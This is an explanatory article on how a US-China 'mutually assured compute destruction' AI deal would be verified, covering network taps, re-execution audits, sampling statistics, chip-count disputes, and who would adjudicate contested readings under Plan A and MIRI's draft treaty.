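# Who Decides a Disputed Verification Reading When AI Rivals Can Destroy Each Other's Compute

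## What is a mutual-destruction AI regime?

In a mutual-destruction AI regime, rival states agree to limit AI development, and each gains the means to destroy the other's AI hardware if the agreement fails. No such regime exists. The clearest proposal for one is *mutually assured compute destruction* (MACD), part of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 Plan A* (July 2026). The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Its scenario describes a deal between the United States and China, called Plan A, that delays superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly every mental task) from 2030 to 2040.

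The group presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. It puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20%, according to 80,000 Hours' July 2026 interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. That range is not firm, since Kokotajlo had already changed his mind about the odds once when he discussed the plan on a Lawfare podcast.

### Why the hardware is the target

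Compute means the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI models, and the data centres that house them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief on what outsiders can check about advanced AI, lists two reasons why compute is convenient to control. Inspectors can measure it, for instance in operations per second or in memory, and only a few companies own much of it. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of the compute useful for AI progress sits in large data centres. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, an account by Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, adds that only a few companies, including Nvidia and Huawei, design AI chips and only a few factories can make them. Algorithms have none of these properties. Anyone can copy an algorithm and, as Kokotajlo says, nobody can really uninvent one.

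The deal exists to prevent an *intelligence explosion*. Once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, they can help build better AI systems, which do the research faster still, and progress that used to take years might take months or weeks. Rival states have two reasons to fear this. First, the country that starts an intelligence explosion before its rivals might turn a six-month lead into an overwhelming military and economic advantage. Kokotajlo gives the example of a Russian government that has nuclear weapons and wonders whether American AI will find a counter to them any month now. Second, the people running the explosion might lose control of what they had built, so a state would have cause to fear its rival's project even if it believed the rival's intentions were good.

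The speed of an intelligence explosion depends on how much compute is available. Plan A holds back research on new algorithms but lets the stock of chips grow, partly for the economic benefits and partly on the view that progress through bigger machines is safer than progress through new designs. Each year of the deal therefore leaves both countries better equipped to race if it collapses. Tom Davidson calculates the effect in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. He uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, so growth by a factor *G* multiplies the speed by 5 raised to the power log₁₀ *G*. By 2033 compute in the scenario has grown about 100-fold, so the explosion would run 5² = 25 times faster, and what would have taken a year would take about two weeks. By 2040 compute has grown by another factor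 of about 100, so the explosion would run 5⁴ = 625 times faster and take about 14 hours.

These figures extrapolate from a modelling assumption, and nobody has observed an intelligence explosion to check it against. In the interview, Kokotajlo gave a less extreme example, in which a country a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be a month away in 2033. In either case, a failed deal could leave the world worse off than no deal.

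MACD addresses that problem. Its stated purpose is to make the build-up reversible, so that if the deal breaks down, the two sides lose the compute they have added since signing and return roughly to where they started.

### How the destruction would work

The arrangement begins with a declaration. Each government makes public where its AI chips are, how many it has and how many more its factories are producing. Most chips are easy to find, since they sit in data centres that use as much electricity as entire power plants produce, and investigators could trace many of the others through the sales records of chip makers. Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project expects the two countries to locate about 98.5% of existing chips in this way. (This is a different quantity from the 99% above, which is the share of useful compute that sits in large data centres to begin with.)

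Next, the two governments move the chips they have located into licensed data centres, where each admits the other's auditors. Auditors in the chip factories confirm that new chips go to the same places. Monitoring devices then take over much of the routine work. Data centres that train new models publish logs of their activity, while those that serve customers keep their customers' data private but have to show that they are not training anything. Kokotajlo thinks that a crash programme could have the new system working in six to eighteen months, that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and that monitoring would afterwards add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the price of each new data centre. Until the devices were ready, inspectors could walk through the data centres and check by hand that the chips were cold and off.

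So far, Plan A resembles an ordinary arms control treaty with unusually intrusive inspection. Unlike such a treaty, it also requires each side to build its new data centres so that the other can disable them. Kokotajlo describes two ways to do this and recommends both, although he thinks either might be enough.

One method is a *kill switch* in the chip. Manufacturers would design new chips to run only while they kept receiving codes from the rival government. American chips would need codes from China, and vice versa. Davidson describes these codes as encrypted "continue" messages. A government could shut down the other side's compute by no longer sending them, without using force or entering the other's territory. The technical weakness is that the chips' owner might hack the mechanism or might have hidden a back door in it from the start.

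The other is *third-country siting*, which Kokotajlo calls the blunt, dumb approach, and which is harder to fool. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, each within easy reach of the other's forces. In *AI 2040*, as quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the two governments choose the countries "least secure against their rival's military intervention" and compensate them with payments, jobs and a share in the AI economy. If the deal dissolves, American and Canadian forces move to seize the Chinese data centres in Canada, and China wrecks its own chips before they arrive. In Mongolia, the roles are reversed. Each owner has a strong motive to destroy its chips, because a rival that captured them intact would hold both the machines and the codes that run them.

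Siting the data centres abroad is meant to keep any destruction away from the rivals' homelands. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese missiles aimed at data centres in Northern Virginia, just outside Washington, could easily start a world war. He would accept any willing hosts, not just Canada or Mongolia, though critics doubt that such an arrangement is politically possible.

MACD spares some hardware because, as Davidson notes, each country in the scenario keeps a stock of chips in "cold storage", out of the rival's reach, in proportion to what it held before the deal. Destruction would therefore return the two countries to a lopsided balance. By 2040 the United States has 35% of the world's compute in use and China has 20%, but their shares of the compute in cold storage are 80% and 8%. If both sides carried out the destruction, China would go from having a little over half as much compute as the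 United States to having a tenth as much. A country with its chip factories and robots intact could soon replace what it had lost, so Plan A confines these to special zones that the rival can also destroy.

### What would set it off

Kokotajlo names several ways the two countries could reach this point. One might start an intelligence explosion and ignore all protests. It might stop showing what its data centres were doing, leaving the other to fear the worst. Or something unrelated to AI, such as a war over Taiwan, might end all cooperation. A war can be detected without instruments, but in the first two cases someone has to infer what is happening inside a data centre, and the inference can be wrong.

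A government that destroyed its rival's compute for any reason would expect to lose its own in return, and the loss would grow as its economy came to depend on AI. Kokotajlo sees this as an advantage. He does not want governments to destroy each other's data centres over a tariff, and he wants the expected loss to be large enough that they would accept it only to stop something they feared more. Davidson doubts that they would accept it even for that reason.

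*A short summary* gives MACD another function besides reversal, which is to punish a state that breaks the rules. Punishment requires more evidence. A government can roll back compute once it knows that a deal has openly collapsed, which will usually be obvious. But before it punishes a state for cheating, it has to establish that the state cheated, and the accused state will have good reason to deny it.

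### How MACD differs from sabotage

The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls MACD "a version of MAIM", or *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*. Under this 2025 theory of deterrence, a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds, with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Both ideas are modelled on nuclear mutual assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in reply.

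The two regimes are similar, but they handle evidence differently, which matters a good deal for disputes. MAIM needs no treaty. A state considering sabotage relies on evidence from its own spies, satellites and hackers. It does not have to show this evidence to anyone, and the target may not learn that it has been accused until its machines begin to fail. Under MACD, the target has agreed to be vulnerable and has let the other side's devices into its buildings. Both governments know what the devices are supposed to record, and both can argue about the result. They could therefore agree in advance how to settle a disagreement over the evidence, which is hardly possible when one side keeps the evidence secret.

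### The basic terms

Verification specialists call the side whose data centre is being checked the *prover* and the side checking it the *verifier*. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* outlines a design in which the prover declares what its computers have been doing. The verifier then tests the declaration using devices added to the data centre and a separate cluster of computers that can send very little information out. In a deal between two powers, each state is the prover in its own data centres and the verifier in its rival's.

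A *reading* is any output of the monitoring system that one side offers as evidence, such as a failed audit, a gap in the records or a chip count that comes out wrong. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation in California, describes a system that separates capturing evidence from evaluating it. Network taps record the traffic between machines, and isolated computers later examine random samples of the record. A reading used to accuse someone therefore depends on both a measurement and a judgement about that measurement.

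Readings can mislead in two ways. A *false alarm* is a reading that indicates a violation by a side that complied. A *missed violation* is a violation that no reading indicates. Suppose a Chinese data centre in Canada declares that it spent the day serving customers as usual. If one sampled record fails to match the declaration because of a faulty cable, the United States has a false alarm. If the data centre was secretly training a new model but every sampled record happens to match, that is a missed violation. Only somebody who already knew the truth could apply these labels with confidence, and the two governments have only the reading and each other's word.

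Under MACD, a false alarm that the verifier believes could lead both countries to lose most of what they have built since the deal began. A missed violation could let the violator reach superintelligence before its rival knew they were racing.

### The missing judge

Under Plan A, either of the two governments can destroy the other's compute on its own authority, as soon as it chooses. The plan has no *adjudicator* to decide whether a disputed verification reading justifies doing so. An adjudicator is a person, body or procedure whose finding both sides have agreed to treat as final.

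The omission is partly deliberate. Kokotajlo rejects a global regulator. Each country would instead regulate its own companies, and a government that disliked what it saw in another country would argue, bargain and threaten until one side gave way. He hopes this would eventually become a more formal process with expert judges. A critique of the scenario, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that a deal without decision procedures is incomplete.

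Kokotajlo's account also assumes that the two governments can see the same facts. His greatest worry is that regulators will wrongly declare a dangerous project safe even though everyone can see it. In a disputed reading, the governments must first settle whether a violation happened at all. When the sampled record in Canada fails to match, Washington may call it a secret training run and Beijing may call it a faulty cable. Under Plan A as it stands, each government judges its own case and can destroy the other's data centres. If Davidson's calculation is right, by 2033 they may have about two weeks to resolve the dispute.

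## What do verification devices report, and how can a reading be disputed?

Under the design that Naci Cankaya drew up for MIRI, if a sampled record failed an audit in Canada, the United States would receive a short code identifying the record and a notice that it had failed, but not the record itself. Washington and Beijing would therefore have very little information to argue about. What they could dispute would depend on how the notice was produced, so it helps to follow one record from its capture to the verdict.

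### From a customer's question to a verdict

Suppose a customer sends a question to an AI model in China's data centre in Canada. China is the prover and the United States is the verifier. The question travels along an optical fibre into a group of a few hundred AI chips, and the answer comes back along the same fibre. Guards, sensors and inspections are meant to ensure that the group has no other useful connection to the outside.

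A *network tap* on the fibre copies traffic without interrupting it. The tap splits the traffic into chunks and computes a *hash* of each one, a short code that identifies its contents. The same data always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody can reconstruct the data from its hash. The tap is deliberately simple, because a simpler device gives an attacker fewer weaknesses to exploit. It can't recognise a question or an answer, and it treats everything on the fibre, including file transfers and maintenance commands, as one long stream.

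The tap then signs each hash with a secret key, so that anyone can check which device produced it, and sends it out of the building. Both governments store the hashes. China also keeps the underlying data and writes a *manifest*, a list of what it claims each stretch of traffic was. China cannot later swap the data for a more innocent version without detection, because the new data would not match the hash the Americans hold.

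Most records go no further, but at any later time the United States can pick hashes at random and require China to produce the data behind them. China feeds the data into a sealed room inside its own data centre. The room may hold as few as three racks of computers, and it communicates with the outside only over links that both sides monitor. The computers in the room first check the data against the hash. They then run the declared computation again and compare the new output with the recorded one, a step called *re-execution*. Finally, they check whether the work served a customer or trained a model, whether the model is on the approved list, and whether the agreement prohibits this use.

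Re-execution needs fast chips, which are too complicated for anyone to vouch for. The MIRI design therefore uses a small, simple computer to control each fast chip. The small computer sends the chip the question but not the answer that China recorded. A corrupted chip could not fake a match, because nothing in its input indicates which answer would pass.

Only a minimal result leaves the room. If the record passes, the computers release the hashes that the United States asked about. If it fails, they identify the hashes of the suspicious data. CIVET, an earlier system for inspecting nuclear warheads, likewise analysed sensitive measurements and gave inspectors only a go or a no-go.

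China would hardly accept anything less private, since the records contain trade secrets and customers' messages. But this privacy makes a dispute harder to resolve because the United States learns that a record failed but not what was in it. To show that the failure was innocent, China may have to reveal the information the sealed room was meant to protect.

### Why each side uses its own chips

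Nobody has an accepted way to prove that a chip contains no hidden functions, so it is hard to use the simpler option, one trusted computer in the room. According to MIRI, researchers in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

Each side brings its own computers. The recommended version of the sealed room has at least three separate sets, one that the prover trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party, which might also serve as a judge. All of them receive identical inputs, and nothing leaves the room unless their outputs match. The outputs would differ if the American computers hid a customer's message in their verdict, or if the Chinese computers passed a record that should have failed.

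This works only if both sides' machines receive the same data, which an *optical splitter* guarantees. The simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together, so that light entering by one leaves by both. It contains no electronics, and an inspector with a microscope can confirm that it is only glass. When the American tap sends out its hashes, a splitter gives China an identical copy. China recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic and confirms that the tap sent nothing else. China's equipment then relays the signal, to strip out any message hidden in its physical form, and another splitter returns a copy of the relayed signal to the American device, which confirms that China changed nothing. The design is nicknamed the "Glass Perimeter" because the boundary between the two sides' electronics is made of glass.

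If the splitters work, neither government can later claim that it received different data from the other, but they can still dispute what the data mean.

### How an audit goes wrong

An audit can break down at three points. First, China may fail to produce the data, or may produce data that do not match the hash. MIRI treats either as an outright failure by the prover. Second, the re-execution may give an output that differs from the recorded one, which could mean that China declared false details, that something malfunctioned or that the computation was not the one China claimed. Third, the computers in the sealed room may reach different results. In that case no verdict leaves the room, and its absence calls for an investigation.

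In the last case, the fault may lie with the accuser's own machine and may even be deliberate. A deliberate fault that stops a verdict sends one bit of information, a yes or a no, out of the room, so the two sides would have to agree in advance on how many such faults to tolerate.

Honest work can fail re-execution because computers round when they do arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives a slightly different total. An AI model adds a huge number of values, and the order depends on the type of chip, the software version, how the chips divide the work and how many requests they process together. A small difference in a total can change which word the model produces. Cankaya has the prover log all of these details so that the audit can repeat the additions in their original order, and he has demonstrated exact repetition with a small open model, Qwen3 4B. The method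 depends on accurate logs. If a technician in Canada updates some software and the log still lists the old version, an ordinary answer to a customer could fail the audit.

A mismatch does not show whether it resulted from cheating, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, or an error in the auditing software. MIRI calls this the *attribution problem*. False alarms will soon destroy the agreement if the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation, but accepting every claim of malfunction gives a cheater a ready excuse. The paper recommends testing the system beforehand to learn what its false alarms look like, and agreeing on steps of increasing disclosure that end in a finding of error or malice. It does not specify the steps, and asks readers for ideas.

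### Other sources of evidence, and what exists today

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance by itself once fully developed. A failed audit could therefore be checked against other layers.

| Layer | What it would produce | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
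| Security features inside AI chips | Logs of what the chips did | Requires trust in the chips' suppliers |
| Network taps | Records of data passing between chips | Unsolved technical and security problems; the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Analog sensors, such as power meters | Physical measurements to compare with the declared work | Unsolved technical problems; probably needs separate trusted computers |
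| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people are in on a violation, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | Accomplices may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Findings from spies, hacking and intercepted signals | Third parties cannot easily check it |

Cankaya's design mainly uses network taps and adds re-execution, which Baker and colleagues discuss alongside the analog sensors. It does not rely on security features inside the chips, because those would require mutual trust in hardware, which he thinks is unattainable.

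A second layer can sometimes resolve a dispute about the first. If China blames a faulty cable for the failed record, power meters can show whether the chips used about as much electricity as the declared work required. A secret training run would probably have used a different amount. The personnel layers can help too. An American agent inside the data centre might know exactly what happened, but Washington could not produce the agent as a witness without losing a source.

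Many of the parts for network taps already exist. Suppliers sell optical splitters in volume, and Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, uses 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy, timestamp and store its network traffic. Cankaya (2026) estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps on the links between a data centre and the outside world would add less than 0.01% to the data centre's upfront cost. Taps on the much heavier internal traffic would add roughly 0.2 to 1.5%, and would probably have to sample the traffic instead of capturing all of it.

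Nobody has combined the parts into a system that two hostile states could rely on. The MIRI paper is a working draft, and its open questions include how to install the taps securely and how to supply the sealed room with power. Its design is also better suited to checking models that serve customers than training. A training run can spread across a whole data centre, so the taps must either surround all of it or sample its heaviest internal traffic. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the monitoring technology for Plan A is one to two years away.

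Baker and colleagues judge that a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until research on them has made substantial progress, whereas whistleblower programmes and interviews need comparatively little preparation. A deal signed soon would therefore rely at first mostly on evidence from people, the kind governments find easiest to dismiss.

### What a clean set of audits establishes

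A large data centre handles far too much traffic for the verifier to check all of it. Random sampling gets round this, and the mathematics is short. Suppose a share *p* of the traffic breaks the rules and every check of a bad record exposes it. One random check then comes up clean with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* checks all come up clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest violation that could plausibly have escaped, set this probability at 5%:

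(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. If *n* random checks produce no failures, the verifier can have 95% confidence that less than 3/*n* of the traffic breaks the rules. With 300 checks the limit is 1%, and with 10,000 it is 0.03%.

The size of the data centre does not appear in the formula, so 300 checks establish as much about a huge facility as about a small one. Needing so few checks might even make the sealed room unnecessary, because each check could use a *zero-knowledge proof*, a mathematical demonstration that a computation took place as declared, which reveals nothing else about it. These proofs are very slow to produce. Proving one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters took about 803 seconds on a single chip. But on MIRI's figures, 100 chips out of a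 fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day, and a day without a failure would rule out a violating share above 0.028%.

A small share of a large total can still be a lot of computation. MIRI's example fleet answers about 17 billion requests a day, and 0.03% of that is around 5 million. Whether 5 million forbidden requests matter depends on what they are for, and the paper doesn't say how much hidden work would be consequential. The verifier can tighten the limit by pooling its results. At 10,000 checks a day, 30 clean days give 300,000 checks and a limit of 0.001%. But the rule covers only the traffic that the taps recorded, not work that bypassed them.

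### What happens when honest audits fail

The rule also assumes that honest records always pass. If, for example, 0.1% of them fail for innocent technical reasons and the United States runs 10,000 audits a day, the data centre will average 10 failures a day even while complying fully. A day without any failures, which the rule requires, would come about once in 60 years.

The verifier could instead look for days with unusually many failures. But if failures are independent, chance alone will produce 18 or more on about 1.4% of days, or roughly five times a year. Suppose the United States counts 18 failures one day. The high count may be due to chance, or China may have begun to break the rules in 0.08% of its traffic, which would raise the average to 18. In a fleet the size of MIRI's example, that is nearly 14 million requests a day. The count fits either explanation, and how much it should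 change American officials' minds depends on what they believed beforehand.

Waiting a week would make luck an implausible explanation, because an honest data centre would average 70 failures in that time and the cheating one 126. China can then dispute the 0.1% failure rate by saying that a software update has made its machines less reliable and that 18 failures a day is now normal. The count alone cannot refute that. Real faults also tend to come in groups, because one bad update or failing rack spoils many records at once, so bad days would be more common than the calculation suggests. A government that planned to cheat would also have a reason to let its equipment become unreliable first.

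The two sides would therefore need to agree on a failure rate, measured before the deal takes effect and again whenever the hardware or software changes. No one has published such a rate for this kind of system, and 0.1% is only an assumption. If engineers could reduce it to one in a million, 10,000 audits a day would produce an innocent failure about once every hundred days, and the two sides could investigate each one.

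### Chips that no device monitors

Everything so far concerns chips inside monitored data centres. An undeclared chip elsewhere produces no reading, so disputes about such chips would depend on estimates of how many exist.

Plan A expects to miss about 1.5% of existing chips. Astral Codex Ten considers the worst case, in which China uses them to train the most dangerous military AI it can, and reports a calculation by the AI Futures Project that this would take more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion. The group estimates, as an 80% range, that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. Such an effort might still leave plenty of ambiguous evidence.

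Outsiders disagree even about how many chips a well-known company makes. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output by the research firm SemiAnalysis and by Bloomberg differ by about 50%, and other published figures are further apart. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* says SemiAnalysis projected 805,000 of Huawei's Ascend AI chips for the year. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most* reports that an American official, Kessler, told a congressional hearing that Huawei's capacity was at or below 200,000. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* (2025) carries a Bloomberg report that implies about 300,000, but only for a single model, the 910C.

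Some of these figures measure different things. Kessler described what Huawei could make in a year, while SemiAnalysis took account of a stockpile of more than 2.9 million *dies* (the pieces of silicon inside chips) that the Taiwanese company TSMC had already made. A treaty would have to specify whether a die in a warehouse counts as a chip. Otherwise, the two governments could agree on what the warehouse held and still disagree about the total number of chips.

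Auditors inside the factories would remove much of this uncertainty for new chips. Older chips are harder to account for, particularly smuggled ones. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in China. Plan A relies on sales records to find chips outside the largest data centres, but those records are least reliable for smuggled chips. However, the world's stock is growing quickly. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, it reaches about 200 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2029, so even the highest estimate of past smuggling would be less than 1% of it.

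Trade statistics illustrate what a dispute over chip counts would be like. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. That wording is appropriately cautious, because the gap alone does not establish its cause.

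An error of a few percent matters more when a deal removes most of the hardware. If the two sides meant to destroy 90% of China's chips but failed to count 5% of them, China would keep 15% instead of 10%, which is 50% more than agreed.

### Four things the two sides could dispute

After a bad reading, the governments might disagree about whether the record is authentic, what computation took place, whether the rules forbid that computation, or whether it is dangerous. Monitoring devices are good for establishing whether the record is authentic, and less useful for each question after that.

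China might dispute the failed record's authenticity by denying that it came from Chinese machines. The devices can usually settle this, because both governments hold the same hashes and the signature identifies the tap. If China cannot or will not produce the data, the agreement can treat that as a violation in itself. Baker and colleagues point out that verifiers could also presume that a state which refuses to cooperate has broken the underlying rule, as in nuclear non-proliferation. However, signed records depend on cryptography, and the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) discloses mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, without naming the algorithms. Someone might also tamper with the devices, so the governments can trust a record no more than they trust the guards and inspections around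 the tap.

Re-executing a declared computation tests whether it produces the recorded output. If it does, little about that record remains to dispute. If it doesn't, the devices show that the declaration and the record are inconsistent, but they may be unable to show why. People then have to examine the cable, read the maintenance logs and talk to the technicians. A suspected hidden data centre also requires human investigation, because there may be no record to re-execute.

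**Whether the rules forbid it.** A computer can reliably check some rules without interpretation, such as whether a model is on an approved list. Other rules require interpretation. Suppose the data centre in Canada has an approved model solve a million mathematics problems, and its owner later uses the solutions to train a new model elsewhere. Every record is genuine, and rerunning the model reproduces every output exactly. Whether a ban on training covers the work in Canada depends on how the negotiators worded the ban.

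MIRI suggests that AI programs could do some of this screening, and cites a protocol in which an AI auditor reads private files and returns only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". This may help sort through millions of records, but China and the United States would each have good reason to reject the opinion of the other's model. The design also lets the verifier recheck old records with better software, which makes cheating riskier because a cheater cannot know what future software will detect. But a record that passed in 2031 could then fail in 2033, and the two sides would have to decide whether the earlier verdict still protected the prover.

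No device measures whether an AI system is dangerous. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that an ideal agreement might restrict dangerous AI directly, perhaps by requiring international approval of a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe. The paper considers this too difficult to specify with current understanding, so it uses the amount of computation in a model's initial training as a proxy. Baker and colleagues similarly argue that verifying compliance with a technical rule does not establish whether the rule addresses the actual risk.

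A proxy can overstate or understate the danger. China could exceed a limit on computation by 2% with a model that worries no one, and the devices would report a clear violation. It could also make a discovery that brings an intelligence explosion closer while staying within every limit, and the devices would report nothing unusual. The US government would then have to judge the threat from expert opinion about a system that its own experts may not have seen.

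## Who would decide under the proposals made so far?

In its scenario, the AI Futures Project works through one dispute between the two governments in detail. In 2031, a Chinese company gets promising early results in *continual learning*, which would let an AI system keep learning on the job from fairly little data. Plan A requires AI companies to publish their research, so companies and nonprofits around the world soon notice and begin arguing about it in public. The technique would be worth a great deal of money, but it would also help any covert project. It would create a safety problem too, because safety cases at the time depend on studying a model before its release, and a model that keeps learning could pick up abilities nobody had studied.

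Chinese regulators think the research is fine, but American regulators and independent risk assessors want a ban. Neither side can overrule the other, so the US president calls Xi Jinping, and they bargain, threaten and yell. Xi eventually agrees to ban the technique if the United States does the same, and the regulators work out the details.

The two governments in this story agree about what the Chinese company is doing and disagree only about whether it is dangerous. After a failed audit in Canada, they would also have to argue about what the company is doing.

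### Plan A: each government judges for itself

Kokotajlo used the same example in his interview with 80,000 Hours to explain why he expects most disputes to stop well short of destruction. The United States might find continual learning alarming, but not enough to destroy China's new data centres and lose its own. It would instead use ordinary pressure, such as tariffs, extra controls or leaving China out of the next Olympics. The more frightening a project is, the more a rival will sacrifice to stop it, so he expects the most frightening projects not to happen. No one rules that a project breaks the agreement, and whether it goes ahead depends on how badly the other side wants it stopped.

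Governments can be mistaken about what needs to be stopped, so Plan A tries to give them better information by having data centres used for AI research publish logs of their activity in real time. Some of Kokotajlo's co-authors thought ordinary auditing would probably be enough, but he did not trust it. A company audited once a month could misbehave between visits. It might also pass off dangerous training as harmless safety research, a deception only an expert would recognise. If the logs are public, rival companies have the expertise to spot the deception and a motive to report it. Kokotajlo compares this to a legal system in which a lawyer argues for each side.

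In that system, the national regulator can act as the judge within one country, but a dispute between two countries has only lawyers and no judge. The published logs also leave out much of what the governments might dispute, because data centres that serve customers keep their records private. The failed record in Canada came from one of these data centres, so rival experts could not examine it, and American officials would know little more than that it had failed. Public scrutiny works much better for assessing a technique that everyone can see than for establishing whether a secret one exists.

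Kokotajlo's "number one concern" is that regulators will approve something dangerous, which could happen even where everything is visible. He thinks this is most likely early in the deal, before they have had time to learn. He also says that anyone who finds the inherent risk of building superintelligence intolerable should prefer to shut AI development down. He worries that regulators will be too trusting, but a disputed reading adds the opposite risk, that a government will be too quick to believe an accusation against its rival.

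More than two governments might end up making such judgements. Kokotajlo points out that Mongolia and Canada could also destroy the data centres, which would be on their soil. He expects a lot of squabbling over who gets the power to destroy them. He would give it to the major powers and withhold it from North Korea, but he leaves the rest to negotiators.

### The objection that this is half a deal

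*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique published in July 2026 soon after the scenario, grants that Plan A explains in detail how governments would see each other's compute and how they could destroy it. It objects that the plan has no procedure for the step in between, deciding which uses of compute to allow. In the scenario, nations ban the practices that most of them, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider unsafe. The critic replies that states sign agreements to avoid settling matters by strength. The World Trade Organization's dispute system, for example, is supposed to produce outcomes that differ from what raw power would dictate. Under Plan A, the critic argues, a government that thought its rival was doing something unsafe could only protest or ruin the rival's economy, and the critic suggests this would lead to regular confrontations like the Cuban Missile Crisis.

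The critic doubts that the gap is an oversight. A procedure that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing, and neither would want to let other countries cast the deciding vote. There is also little reason to expect bargaining by strength to lead to wise decisions, although the governments in the scenario usually make them.

One of Plan A's authors replied in the comments that the team had debated how much structure to impose and still thought it had chosen well, but would gladly adopt a better structure if someone proposed one that worked. In the meantime, the author argued, public research and the threat of destruction would significantly improve on the status quo, even if governments had to muddle through each dispute.

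The critic answered that the lack of structure might prevent anyone from signing. By signing Plan A, a leader would accept a definite danger, that a rival could cripple the national economy, in return for protection against a danger that seemed vague and uncertain. The critic also compared the plan with nuclear deterrence, which works partly because radar can show whether missiles are in the air. Deterrence would work much less well if the only warning of a launch came from a panel of experts "notorious for disagreeing among themselves", and the critic thinks this is the situation with AI.

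Plan A and its critic can both be right. Governments that muddle through with good information may well do better than governments that race in secret, which is the comparison behind Plan A. The critic asks whether governments would sign, and what they would do when a dispute arose. But the World Trade Organization is a weaker example than it looks, because a written procedure restrains a great power only while that power lets it operate. The organization's appeals body stopped hearing cases in 2019 after the United States blocked the appointment of new judges.

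### A treaty with an agency and a council

MIRI has drafted the institutions that Plan A leaves out. MIRI's best-known text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by its researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The draft has a different aim from Plan A. It would ban the development of superintelligence everywhere, prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and restrict research on better algorithms. MIRI describes the draft as an illustration and admits that its drafters are not well versed in international law.

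The treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a technical staff and a 15-member Executive Council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council, including the United States and China, would each have a seat, and ten elected countries would fill the rest. Each member would have one vote and no member would have a veto, so if all 15 voted, eight could find that China or the United States had broken the treaty.

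Suppose the United States brought the failed record in Canada to this council on a Monday morning. Under Article XI, which covers disputes, it would notify China and the agency. China would have 36 hours, until Tuesday evening, to acknowledge the complaint, and five days, until Saturday, to explain the failure. If Washington was not satisfied with the explanation, it could ask the council to adjudicate. The council could then have the agency's staff collect documents and hold closed technical sessions, or it could vote for a *challenge inspection*, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host government would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours, and officials could search anyone leaving in the meantime. Both the accuser and the accused would have to approve the inspectors. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

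A council that found a violation could order more monitoring, require the offender to give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend the use of force. The draft has no deadline for the council's decision.

Two other provisions would simplify disputes by settling in advance who has to prove what. Under Article II, anyone who develops AI without authorisation and beyond the treaty's limits is assumed to be trying to build superintelligence. The council therefore has to decide only whether a forbidden training run took place, not whether it was dangerous. This avoids the argument over continual learning, but it also means that a harmless run just over the limit is treated as an attempt at superintelligence. If the agency cannot tell what a group of chips is doing, Article VII requires those chips to be off until it can. If the evidence from Canada remained unclear, China would therefore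 lose the use of its machines but would not be found guilty of anything.

The agency could also rerun declared work at its own facility. Neither government would then have to rely on the other's computers, but China would have to trust an international staff with data that it would otherwise keep inside its own building.

### The right to act first

Article XII lets any member state take *protective action* if there is "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or is about to, so the council's decision is not final. The action can be a cyberattack, the seizure of chips or a military strike on a data centre. It must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and except in emergencies the state must first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. The state must also publish its targets and the conditions on which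 it will stop.

The acting state needs no prior authorisation. It decides for itself whether the evidence is credible and whether there is an emergency, and the council reviews its decision afterwards. The council can punish the state if it finds that the strike was unnecessary, but only after the data centre has been destroyed. In an emergency, the United States would therefore have much the same freedom under this treaty as under Plan A, except that it would have to explain itself publicly and face a review.

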